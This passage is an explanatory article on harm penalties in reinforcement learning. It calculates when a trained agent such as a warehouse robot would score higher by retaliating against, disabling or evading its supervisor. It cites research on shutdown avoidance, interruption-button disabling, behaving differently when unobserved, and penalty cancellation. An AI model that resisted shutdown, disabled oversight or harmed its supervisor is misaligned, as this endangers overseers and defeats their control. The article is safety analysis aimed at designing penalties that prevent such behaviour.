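# Harm penalties and retaliation in reinforcement learning agents

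## What retaliation by a trained agent would be

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result of a program's actions, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A developer can discourage the program from hurting people by adding a harm penalty, which subtracts a large amount from the score whenever the program harms a human. The penalty is, loosely speaking, a punishment, and people who are punished sometimes hit back at whoever punished them. Whether a trained program could end up with a reason to do the same depends a good deal on who does the punishing and on which of several behaviours "retaliation" means.

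Take a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse. A human supervisor watches it, and the robot loses points whenever it strikes someone.

### How reward trains an agent

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent and an environment that exchange signals in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which for a robot might be its position, its joint angles and its camera readings. The agent then picks an action, such as a voltage for each motor, and one step later it gets a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot arm gets +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small negative reward for jerky movement. For a robot that collects empty soda cans, the chapter suggests negative rewards when it bumps into things or "when somebody yells at it", and a harm penalty is a larger negative reward of the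 same kind.

The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a penalty that arrives a hundred steps from now keeps about 37 percent of its weight. With γ at 0.9 it keeps almost none, and with γ at 0 only the next reward matters.

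Retaliation is an act that harms the punisher and that the agent does because of the earlier punishment. The state has to contain everything about the past that bears on the future. Suppose the supervisor penalised the robot on Monday, and the penalty left no trace in the robot's state on Tuesday, with no log entry, stored memory or change in the surroundings. If the penalty didn't change the policy either, the robot's action probabilities are exactly what they would have been without it, so nothing the robot does on Tuesday can be retaliation for the penalty.

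Penalties in training are meant to change the policy. The essay *Models don't get reward* describes how this works for the simplest algorithms. The model acts in several episodes (separate runs of the task), a reward function then scores the model's actions, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The score is never an input to the network. After a penalty of 100 points for striking a worker, the robot is somewhat less likely to strike workers, but it has no record that anyone penalised it. Once the robot is deployed, the developer may freeze its parameters, and there may be no reward.

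Readers of the essay listed several exceptions. Many algorithms train a second component, a value function, which learns from the rewards directly and often shares parameters with the policy. Decision Transformers, which generate actions the way a language model generates text, take reward as an explicit input. One reader objected that the human brain is in much the same position as the model, since experience also alters the brain's connections. Another replied that a brain also stores what it did and what happened next, while the training algorithm only passes the model's outputs on for scoring. The objection seems to overlook this stored record, which an agent would need to hold a grudge. A robot with a memory or access to its own logs could have such a record however its developers trained it.

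*Reward is not the optimization target* makes a stronger claim, that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. On this view, reward builds habits into the network rather than giving it a goal. If that is right, a harm penalty makes the robot tend to avoid certain acts but gives it no particular aversion to penalties or to the people who give them. The argument is about what training tends to produce, so a particular network may differ. It still implies that calculating which acts raise the return shows what training favours, but not what a given network has learned.

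### Who does the punishing

An agent has the least scope for retaliation when the punisher is a trainer who enters negative rewards. The trainer is often outside the environment, scoring a simulated robot that cannot reach anyone. When training runs in episodes, each one starts afresh, so in the formal model nothing the robot does in one episode can lead to milder treatment in the next.

An overseer who stops the robot is in a different position, because the robot loses the reward it would have gone on to collect. This loss happens while the robot is running, in deployment as well as in training, and the robot may be able to observe both the stop button and the person beside it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if a shutdown means a return of zero, an agent that expects more than zero does better by preventing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on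 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, and asks that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls the agent cannot tamper with.

Finally, the punisher may be another agent in the same environment. For example, a second robot might block the aisle after ours has jumped the queue for the charging dock. No one needs to enter a penalty, because the delay lowers our robot's reward. The second robot may also be learning. If our robot retaliates in a way that lowers the second robot's reward for blocking the aisle, the second robot may do it less often. Retaliation can therefore increase our robot's reward, which it cannot do against a trainer the robot has no way to reach.

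A human supervisor can fill all of these roles in one afternoon, so an auditor who finds that the robot behaves badly towards the supervisor still has to find out which role it is reacting to.

### Four behaviours under one name

Deterrence means making future punishment less likely by leaving the punisher worse off for punishing. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that human revenge evolved to deter. On their account, an aggressor who suffers for one attack expects to gain less from another, and onlookers expect to gain less from attacking too. They reserve the word "revenge" for acts produced by a mechanism with that function. This excludes shaping, such as when a behaviourist trains her rats to avoid the first left turn in a maze. A harm penalty in training is shaping in this sense, so the trainer is not taking revenge.

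An agent is vengeful if it values harm to those who wronged it, whether or not the harm brings any later benefit. McCullough and colleagues quote a similar definition of revenge from the philosopher Jon Elster: an attempt, at some cost or risk to oneself, to make others suffer because they have made one suffer. In people, vengefulness is hard to separate from retaliation meant to deter, since a taste for revenge may exist because it deterred others, but a trained agent could have either without the other.

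Disabling the punisher means removing someone's ability to punish or interrupt, regardless of what they did before. Leike and colleagues built a small simulated warehouse to test for it. The agent has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a longer path to step on a button that switches the interruption off. The button raises the expected return even for an agent that has never been interrupted, so pressing it is not revenge. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe the same danger in an agent that learns to disable the red button used to interrupt it. If the much-repeated story about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator fits any category, it fits this one.

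The last possibility is that an agent trained on human demonstrations or text copies how people respond to an insult or injury, including by retaliating. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists this among the ways a system could acquire spite. Copying concerns where the behaviour came from, so it can overlap with the other possibilities. An agent might copy an act without valuing its result, or it might learn to value the result too.

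Suppose the supervisor stopped the robot yesterday, and today it drops a crate in her path. The act alone fits all four descriptions. To tell them apart, one has to change the circumstances and see whether the robot still drops the crate.

| | She cannot learn that the robot did it | She punished it but no longer has the power to | She has the power but has never used it | Same payoffs, but nothing resembles a human quarrel |
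|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No | No | No, there is nothing to answer | Yes |
| Vengefulness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disabling the punisher | Yes, if the act removes her power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Probably, since people do | Probably | Rarely | Less often |

In the first column, the act has to stay hidden from everyone whose later conduct could matter to the robot, because deterrence also works on onlookers.

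Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) ran this test on people in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*. They had 111 men play 54 one-shot games each. In every game, the player could entrust money to a stranger and afterwards pay to reduce the stranger's earnings, at 0.10 Swiss francs for each 0.20 removed. The stranger received a message about the punishment in the open games but never found out about it in the hidden ones. Players punished strangers more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share, even in the hidden games, where punishment could not deter. They punished more often and more heavily in the open games, so deterrence was also a motive. When a computer decided what the stranger sent back, players punished the most unfair returns less in the hidden games, so dislike of unequal outcomes could not fully explain the punishment.

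The same control can be applied in the warehouse by having a power fault halt the robot for as long as the supervisor's stop did. If the robot also drops the crate in her path after the fault, the drop is not a response to her punishment. Asking punishers for their reasons is a poorer method, at least with people. The players' reported retributive motives did not correlate with how much retributive punishment they had handed out.

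Even hidden punishment may come from habit rather than vengefulness. *Does suffering suffice?*, an experimental study of the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, notes that people who punish in secret might be following a rule of thumb, acting on a concern for reputation that has become habit. A robot could form a similar habit. If every act of retaliation in training was visible to its target, the policy may never have learned to treat hidden retaliation differently, and retaliation learned as deterrence would then pass the test for vengefulness. The result is weak evidence unless training included both hidden and visible cases.

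### Why the penalty does not settle the matter

A harm penalty large enough to prevent harm in general would seem to prevent retaliation against humans too, because such retaliation is itself harm to a human. If the robot injures a worker and loses 100 points, ramming the supervisor who entered the score loses it another 100 and recovers none of the first 100.

A harm penalty covers retaliation if someone or something detects the act, the act falls under the definition of harm, and the penalty still applies when the act happens. Each of these conditions can fail.

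Leike and colleagues designed a task in which detection sometimes fails. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. A shortcut crosses a tile that deducts 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. To maximize the visible reward, it should take the long way round when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. The designers actually wanted the penalty to apply every time, so they also keep a hidden score that deducts the 30 points whenever the agent crosses the tile. Across their set of tasks, the two learning algorithms they tried became fairly good at the visible reward and did poorly on hidden scores of this kind. Leike and colleagues say this was to be expected, since neither algorithm contains anything that would make it do otherwise.

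Flaws in the definition of harm are harder to notice. If a reward function penalizes only collisions between the robot and a human body, the robot loses no reward for locking a supervisor in the cold store or filing a false report that gets her dismissed, though both are harm in the ordinary sense.

The penalty may never be applied if the injury incapacitates the supervisor who would have entered it. If the penalty comes late, the discount factor reduces its weight. In deployment there may be no penalty at all, but a policy that learned in training to avoid harming people can keep avoiding it. The policy can also keep an exception it learned for supervisors who are not looking.

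It makes sense, then, to first calculate whether retaliation raises the agent's return, accounting for the chance of detection and the delay. If it does, the next step is to set the penalty so that it no longer does, and to check whether the new penalty gives the agent more to gain from disabling the punisher, an incentive that can exist without any earlier grievance. Simulations can then show whether a preference for retaliation spreads through a population, and what learning agents do when they can punish one another. Tests for vengefulness in a trained network come after these steps because they have to rule out ordinary incentives first. Language-model agents need separate tests because they have learned from a great deal of writing by people who retaliate.

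## Working out whether retaliation pays under the agent's objective

Suppose the robot has already lost 20 points to its supervisor this morning and now has to pick its next action. Its total, counted from the start of the shift, splits into what has happened and what is still to come:

total = (R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Rₜ) + γᵗG

Here t is the number of steps so far and G is the return from now on. The part in brackets is the same whatever the robot does next. If complying would bring in 5 more points and ramming the supervisor would bring in 3, the comparison is between −20 + 5 and −20 + 3, and the 20 lost points cancel. The factor γᵗ scales the future return equally for both options, so it doesn't change which is better. Under a policy that maximises the return, the robot hits back only if doing so raises some later reward.

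The morning's penalties can still affect the choice by giving the robot information or changing its situation. Two punishments in an hour suggest a strict supervisor, so the robot should expect more of them. A long stop may have left it with less battery. Hitting the supervisor may teach her to punish less only if she connects the blow with her own punishing, which is easier when the blow comes soon afterward. In that case the robot would hit back soon after a penalty, but its reason would be the future punishments it expects to avoid.

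The cancellation depends on the objective being a sum of rewards. If a developer gives a single bonus for finishing the day above zero, a robot that is 20 points down may have reason to try a risky action, with a small chance of a large gain, that a robot at zero would avoid. Its choice still depends only on its distance from the threshold, so losing 20 points to a power fault would have the same effect as losing them to a supervisor.

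It also matters that the supervisor reacts to what the robot does rather than to what she predicts it would do. If she knew that the robot always retaliates, she might never punish it. The policy could then serve the robot's objective when judged from the start of the shift, even though striking the blow would gain nothing.

### Three policies compared

Suppose the supervisor forbids the robot to cut across a pedestrian walkway, and cutting across saves time worth b = 1 point per step. On each step that the robot cuts across, she punishes it with probability p = 0.2, and it loses L = 10 points if punished. She never punishes the robot when it complies.

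The robot can also spend one step retaliating, for example by penning the supervisor in with crates. It loses c = 2 points for the lost time, plus a harm penalty H if anyone or anything detects the retaliation, which happens with probability d. From the next step on, the supervisor is more cautious and punishes with probability q = 0.05. All these numbers are invented, but an auditor could replace them with estimates.

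A robot that complies gets 0 a step. One that carries on and absorbs the punishments gets 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 a step. One that retaliates and then carries on pays c + dH at once and gets 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on every later step. With discounting, all the later steps together count as

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

steps, which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Points per step | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
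|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on and absorb the punishments | −1 | −10 | −100 |
| Retaliate once, then carry on | 0.5, from the next step | 2.5 − dH | 47.5 − dH |

Retaliation beats complying only if c + dH is below 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. If detection is certain, the harm penalty has to exceed 2.5 in one case and 47.5 in the other. Nothing about the warehouse has changed between the two, only a training setting. If the robot expects to get away with half its attacks, d is 0.5 and the required penalty doubles, to 5 or 95. (What counts as harm, and how well a system can detect it, are questions for setting the penalty.)

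The thresholds assume that the robot could have complied. Suppose it can't, because the only route to the loading bay crosses the walkway. Its alternative to retaliating is now to lose a point a step. In general, if the best alternative pays a points a step and carrying on after retaliation pays r, retaliation pays when

c + dH + a < (r − a) × γ/(1 − γ)

The extra a on the left is the reward the agent would have received from the alternative during the step it spends retaliating. With a = −1 and certain detection, the harm penalty has to exceed 12.5 at γ = 0.9 and 147.5 at γ = 0.99 to make retaliation unprofitable. A supervisor who punishes a robot for something it cannot avoid therefore gives it much more to gain from retaliating.

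Heavier ordinary punishments discourage retaliation if the robot can comply, but encourage it if the robot can't. If each punishment deducts 20 points instead of 10, carrying on after retaliation earns 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0 points a step. That is no better than complying, so a robot that can comply has no reason to retaliate, even without a harm penalty. A robot that can't comply now loses 3 points a step if it absorbs the punishments. Retaliation prevents that whole loss, compared with 1.5 points a step before. An auditor who finds retaliation in training should check whether the robot could have avoided punishment by complying before recommending a harsher one.

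### When hitting back brings more punishment

The calculation so far assumes that retaliation works as intended. If it instead makes the supervisor angrier and she punishes with probability 0.3, the robot loses an average of 2 points per step by carrying on. That is worse than absorbing the original punishments, and retaliation does not pay at any discount factor in this case.

Retaliation that only partly succeeds may not be enough either. Carrying on earns the robot a net gain only if the supervisor's punishment probability falls below b/L, here 0.1. If retaliation cuts that probability from 0.2 to 0.12, the robot still loses 0.2 points a step by carrying on and would do better to comply, however far ahead it looks. A robot that cannot comply would gain 0.8 points a step from the same cut, so it might well retaliate.

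Alternatively, the supervisor may punish the attack once but give in over the long run. Suppose that with probability one half she adds a single extra punishment on the step after the attack. At γ = 0.9 the robot's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 points, which equals the gain from retaliation before subtracting the points lost by attacking. At γ = 0.99 the expected loss is 4.95 points against a gain of 49.5, so a possible single reprisal does little to discourage a far-sighted robot.

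The robot may not know which kind of supervisor it has. Suppose retaliation is equally likely to lower her punishment probability to 0.05 and to raise it to 0.3. If the robot keeps disobeying however she reacts, it averages −0.75 points a step, so retaliation isn't worthwhile. But if it can tell at once how she has reacted, and complies when the attack has backfired, it keeps the gain from a success and loses only the points it gave up to retaliate after a failure. This halves the expected gain, to 2.25 at γ = 0.9 and 24.75 at γ = 0.99. With certain detection, the harm penalty must then exceed 0.25 at γ = 0.9 or 22.75 at γ = 0.99 to make retaliation not worthwhile. Auditing retaliation as a fixed plan therefore risks underestimating the incentive for a robot that can back down.

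In practice, a punisher may change her behaviour gradually as she learns. Experiments with learning opponents are a better guide to this change than a fixed q.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent with γ = 0, or with only one step left, never gains from retaliation in this example, because it would lose at least 2 points and the benefit would arrive too late to count.

With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the gain is half a point for each step that remains after the attack. Without a harm penalty, retaliation increases the robot's total reward when more than 4 steps remain. With a harm penalty of 10 and certain detection, more than 24 must remain, so in a 100-step shift the robot has a reason to retaliate only up to step 75. A tester could check whether retaliation stops towards the end of an episode, which would fit deterrence, since an agent that valued the harm itself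 would not have this reason to stop.

For tasks that never end, *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) takes the goal to be the average reward per step over a long time, and treats the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the problem. Under that goal, no finite penalty for a single attack is large enough to deter the robot in the example, because a one-time penalty averages out to zero over endless steps, while the half-point benefit recurs at every step.

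This result assumes that the supervisor stays cautious forever, but people forget or change jobs. If she returns to her old habits after 20 steps, one attack is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 points without discounting, and a harm penalty above 8 removes the incentive even for an agent that maximises its average reward. At γ = 0.99, the attack is worth about 9 points, so the penalty has to exceed about 7, compared with 47.5 when the effect is permanent. How long intimidation lasts can matter as much as the discount factor, but an auditor can read only the discount factor from the training configuration.

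The value of retaliation also depends on the length of a step. Suppose engineers run the same warehouse with steps a tenth as long, so that a step of cutting across earns 0.1 points and brings punishment with probability 0.02, or 0.005 after retaliation. The robot gains 0.05 points a step. If the engineers leave γ at 0.99, retaliation is worth 4.95 points instead of 49.5, because 99 steps now cover a tenth of the time.

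### Objectives that count the punisher's loss

So far, the supervisor's suffering has mattered only because it changed what she did next, but some objectives reward it directly. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, lowering the opponent's score is as good as raising one's own. Researchers who train agents to attack other agents sometimes apply this idea to games that aren't zero-sum. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker's reward in earlier work was its own gain minus the victim's reward.

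Give the warehouse robot that objective, and suppose the attack costs the supervisor D = 15 points and nothing else the robot does affects her score. Retaliation now beats complying when

c + dH < D + 0.5γ/(1 − γ)

If detection is certain, the harm penalty has to exceed 17.5 at γ = 0.9 and 62.5 at γ = 0.99 to deter an attack. The difference is bigger at γ = 0, where an agent that looks only one step ahead had no reason to attack before and now attacks unless the penalty exceeds 13.

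The number of others the agent compares itself with also matters. If the objective is the robot's score minus the average score of ten others, the supervisor's 15 points count for only 1.5. That is less than the 2 points the robot loses by spending time on the attack, so the one-step agent leaves her alone again.

Past penalties cancel out under this objective too. The robot gains the same 15 points by attacking a supervisor who has never punished it or a bystander whose score counts in the same way. Because the gain doesn't depend on who wronged the robot, it is neither retaliating in the sense used here nor being vengeful.

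A more extreme objective drops the agent's own reward altogether. *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues, 2021) defines a purely antagonistic agent as one that minimises its victim's value over time, where value is the return the victim can expect from its current position. For such an agent, c and H drop out of the calculation because they are its own losses, which the objective ignores. Even a harm penalty of a million points has no effect unless the designer adds it to the objective as a separate term.

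Agents trained this way may act in ways that no self-interested player would. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the term self-sabotage for behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game. In its small example, the aim is to train a robust partner for cooperation, but an adversary trained to minimise the other player's reward settles on the one action that always leaves that player with −1.

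Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues found in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that whether the antagonistic objective produces effective attacks depends on the game. They trained several attackers over 100,000 games against a fixed opponent and compared them with a normal learner rewarded by the game. At the board game Breakthrough, the normal learner won almost no games, and its games lasted about 21 moves. The antagonistic attacker, whose reward was the negative of the opponent's value, won about 40 percent of its games, which lasted about 90 moves. At Havannah, where the opponent was weaker, this attacker won no more often than the normal learner, which won about 40 percent of its games.

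The long games follow from the objective. When the only reward is for winning, an opponent that is n moves from a certain win has a value of γⁿ, so lowering that value means delaying the win. The attacker could read the opponent's value function directly, which Fujimoto and colleagues call a type of cheating, and a robot has no such access to its supervisor. The opponent also hadn't punished anyone. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to act on a wish-like objective when someone supplies it, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training with penalties would ever produce one.

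### Adding the same number to every reward

A developer who finds the penalties discouraging might add 5 to the reward at every step. In an endless task, this doesn't change which policy is best. At γ = 0.9, it adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the return of every policy, so complying is worth 50, absorbing 40 and retaliating 52.5 − dH. The gaps between them are the same as in the table. If the developer subtracted 5 instead, every reward might look like a punishment, but retaliation would still be worthwhile in the same cases.

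Adding a constant to every reward can still impair learning. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods performed much worse after such a shift, because the estimates have to capture a large common offset before small differences between actions show up. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward solved this. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that the technique improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested. A constant may therefore affect whether, and how soon, a robot learns that retaliation scores better under its objective.

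Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function are safe in this sense. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe. So is adding a term that depends on a potential, a number Φ assigned to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

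When the added reward does not have this form, an agent can learn to collect it in a loop. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Similarly, a robot that earned points for helping an injured worker, and lost none for causing the injury, could keep earning points by injuring workers and then helping them.

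Making the agent lose as many points for an injury as it gains from the recovery would repair this, but it can leave the penalty too weak to deter harm. A harm penalty is supposed to change the best policy, and the theorem implies that a potential-based penalty can't. Suppose a developer scores the robot on changes in a safety index, so that it loses 100 points when a worker is hurt and regains 100 when she recovers. Without discounting, and if she always recovers before the task ends, the two cancel and the penalty deters nothing. At γ = 0.99, with recovery ten steps after the injury, the regained points are worth 90.4 at the time of the injury. The net penalty is therefore 9.6 points, far below the 47.5 needed to make retaliation unprofitable in the three-policy example.

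### When the agent can end the episode

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best once the agent can influence when the episode ends. The agent receives the constant only until then, so a policy that ends the episode early collects it fewer times than one that continues.

Naik and colleagues give the simple example of a grid in which the agent loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to get there as fast as possible. Adding one point to every reward makes them all zero, so wandering forever is as good as reaching the goal.

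Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot subtracts one point at every step to make it hurry. At γ = 0.9, complying then has a return of −10. Suppose also that attacking the supervisor triggers an emergency stop that ends the episode. The robot loses c + dH for the attack, plus one point for that final step. With c = 2, attacking has a return of −3 − dH, which is higher than the return from complying whenever dH is below 7. At γ = 0.99, complying has a return of −100, so attacking has the higher return whenever dH is below 97.

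The attack in this case increases the robot's return because it ends the episode, which stops the loss of one point per step. It doesn't deter anyone, since there is no later punishment to prevent. Without the per-step loss, the robot would lose at least 2 points by attacking and gain nothing, so complying would be better at any discount factor. If the robot can also end the episode harmlessly, such as by parking itself and switching off, doing that instead avoids both the 2-point loss and the harm penalty.

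*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The paper defines death as receiving no further observations or rewards and taking no further actions. It shows that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always zero. If rewards are never negative and some course of action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death, but if all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

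Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself if it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. In the warehouse, for example, if attacking the supervisor is the only way to make everything stop, negative rewards give the robot a reason to attack her. Martin and colleagues also warn that the agents they analyse can't be computed and that real ones may behave differently.

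The hidden zero at the end of an episode also causes problems in ordinary systems, such as imitation learning systems in which an agent learns a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes how rewards that can never be negative encourage the agent to loop near the expert's path instead of finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how rewards that are always negative lead the agent to end the episode as soon as possible.

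A designer can avoid the problem by giving the ending an explicit value and shifting that value along with everything else. In the example where the robot loses one point per step, it would have to lose 10 points on the first step after the episode ends if γ = 0.9, or 100 if γ = 0.99, to match the discounted total it would have lost by continuing. The total deduction is then the same for every policy, and attacking the supervisor to trigger the emergency stop is again worse than complying.

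*DSSE* (Castanares, de Abreu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents learned to take the exit. DSSE simulates a sea rescue in which drones search a grid for a shipwrecked person. In early experiments, a drone lost 1,000 points for leaving the grid, but a drone that stayed and failed to find anyone ended up with about −2,000, so the agents learned to leave immediately. The designers raised the penalty for leaving to 100,000 so that the agents would quickly learn to stay.

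Castanares and colleagues reasoned the same way about collisions. In the text, the penalty is 2,000 points for a collision and 1,000 for failing to find the person, because if the collision penalty were the smaller one, the drones would learn to crash to avoid the larger. The paper's summary of rewards lists 100,000 for a collision, so it isn't clear which value the software used. The paper also doesn't say how many runs the early experiments included, and the story is best read as a developer's account of a bug. The arithmetic is still sound, and it applies to harm penalties even when no supervisor or grievance is involved. If the warehouse robot loses 2,000 points for missing a delivery, and shoving a worker aside would get the delivery there on time, then with a harm penalty of 1,000, shoving the worker still gives the robot a higher score.

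## Setting the penalty for harm

Once a developer knows that an agent would score higher by attacking its supervisor, the obvious remedy is to subtract more points for harm. The developer then has to decide how many points to subtract, what counts as harm, how to detect it, and whether to forbid it in some other way instead.

### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from harm removes the incentive to cause it, and the designer doesn't have to predict how the victim will react. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on agents learning Atari games. They declared certain events catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, and set the penalty above the best total discounted reward an agent could earn in an episode. The margin was 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. Road Runner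 needs a large penalty because agents learn to die on purpose at the right moment to replay an easy level, which earns more than the next one.

If the agent can lose points as well as earn them, causing harm may also help it avoid losses, so the penalty has to exceed the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In the walkway example, the robot gains at most 1 point a step and loses at most 9. At γ = 0.99, its return lies between −900 and 100, so a penalty of 1,000 is always enough if detection is certain. This is about twenty times the threshold from the exact calculation, but the designer can calculate it without knowing anything about the supervisor.

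### When the training code changes the penalty

For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a learning algorithm that clips rewards, turning every reward into +1 or −1. The catastrophe in this game was shooting one's own defensive barriers. They could not make the penalty for this exceed the return, because clipping would have turned any penalty into −1, and two extra hits on the enemy soon afterwards would have outweighed it.

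Clipping the warehouse robot's rewards would have the same effect. A 100-point penalty for ramming someone would count no more than the one point the robot gains from a step across the walkway. Dividing all rewards by 100, as Saunders and colleagues did in Road Runner, is harmless. An auditor should therefore check both the reward function and the rewards the learning algorithm receives.

A newer training method can cancel the size of the penalty altogether. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers use to train language models, the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose three attempts earn 0 and a fourth injures someone and earns −H. The average is −H/4 and the standard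 deviation is 0.433H, so the harmful attempt gets a score of

(−H + H/4) / 0.433H = −1.73

whether H is 10 or 10,000.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found this cancellation while training a model that answers requests about images. The training procedure automatically raised the weight on harmful answers to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model still gave harmful help on 10.2 percent of adversarial test prompts, compared with 8.9 percent without the weight. The weight takes effect if the developer leaves out the division or standardises the harm score separately from the rest of the reward.

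A huge penalty hides differences in reward among the harmless attempts. If four attempts earn 5, 3, 1 and −10,000, the first three end up with scores within 0.001 of one another, so the model learns almost nothing from that group about which harmless attempt was best.

### What a large penalty costs

Large penalties also discourage useful work that carries a small risk of accidents. Suppose the robot earns 5 points for each trip down an aisle it shares with people, each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally injuring someone, and people notice every accident. With a penalty above 5,000, the robot does better to stay out of the aisle. If half of all deliberate attacks are detected, a penalty just above 95 deters the attack on the supervisor and still keeps the robot working in the aisle. If only one attack in 200 is detected, the penalty has to exceed 9,500 to deter the attack, so no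 penalty can do both. Better detection would solve this by lowering the penalty needed for deterrence.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compared three ways of training a robot in a small grid world to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. The first was ordinary training, the second added large penalties for unsafe actions, and the third added a shield, a separate program that stops unsafe actions. Only the agent trained with large penalties failed to reach the maximum reward.

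In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) report results that are harder to interpret. They trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, with a penalty of 100 points for losing. A simple agent won 54 of 100 games after training with the penalty alone, and 96 after training and playing with a shield. But this agent could observe only its distance to the next apple, so it could not have learned where the other snake was from a penalty of any size.

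Even a penalty of the right size may not eliminate harm. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero. Clipping can't explain this in Pong or Road Runner. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced it to forgetting. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops receiving penalties for them, and as the network goes on learning other things, it loses what it learned from the penalties. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

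Saunders and colleagues blocked agents' catastrophic actions and counted how often the agents attempted them. Agents that were still learning attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers turned learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action. A developer who keeps training a robot after deployment should therefore keep showing it examples of penalised harm, or regularly test whether it still avoids harm.

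### Harm the robot causes and harm that happens

Suppose the reward function deducts 100 points for every injury in the warehouse, whoever causes it. A worker is about to reverse a forklift into two colleagues he hasn't seen. The robot can't warn them in time, but it can knock him out of his seat, which would injure him. The robot would lose 200 points by doing nothing but only 100 by knocking him down, so the penalty gives it a reason to use force against a person.

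Raising the penalty makes this worse. At 1,000 points per injury, the robot's gain from attacking the driver rises from 100 points to 1,000. The robot also doesn't need to be sure that he will hit both colleagues, because attacking has the higher expected score whenever the chance of that is above one half. The attack isn't retaliation, but the same arithmetic would apply to attacking a supervisor if the robot expected one of her orders to lead to two injuries.

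If the penalty covers only injuries that the robot causes, the robot loses 100 points for knocking the driver down and none for doing nothing. It then has no reason to attack him. It also has no reason to sound its horn, even if that would help, because it would lose half a point of working time. A developer who wants the robot to give warnings has to reward them separately, except when the robot itself created the danger.

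Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a milder version of the problem. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can enlarge or shrink the investment, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant whose objective subtracts a penalty for the variance of the return never makes this trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment. The objective doesn't distinguish losses that the market would have caused anyway from losses that the assistant causes, so the assistant overrides Alice to prevent both.

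### Comparing with what would have happened

To separate the two kinds of loss, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If U is how well off the person is, the harm is

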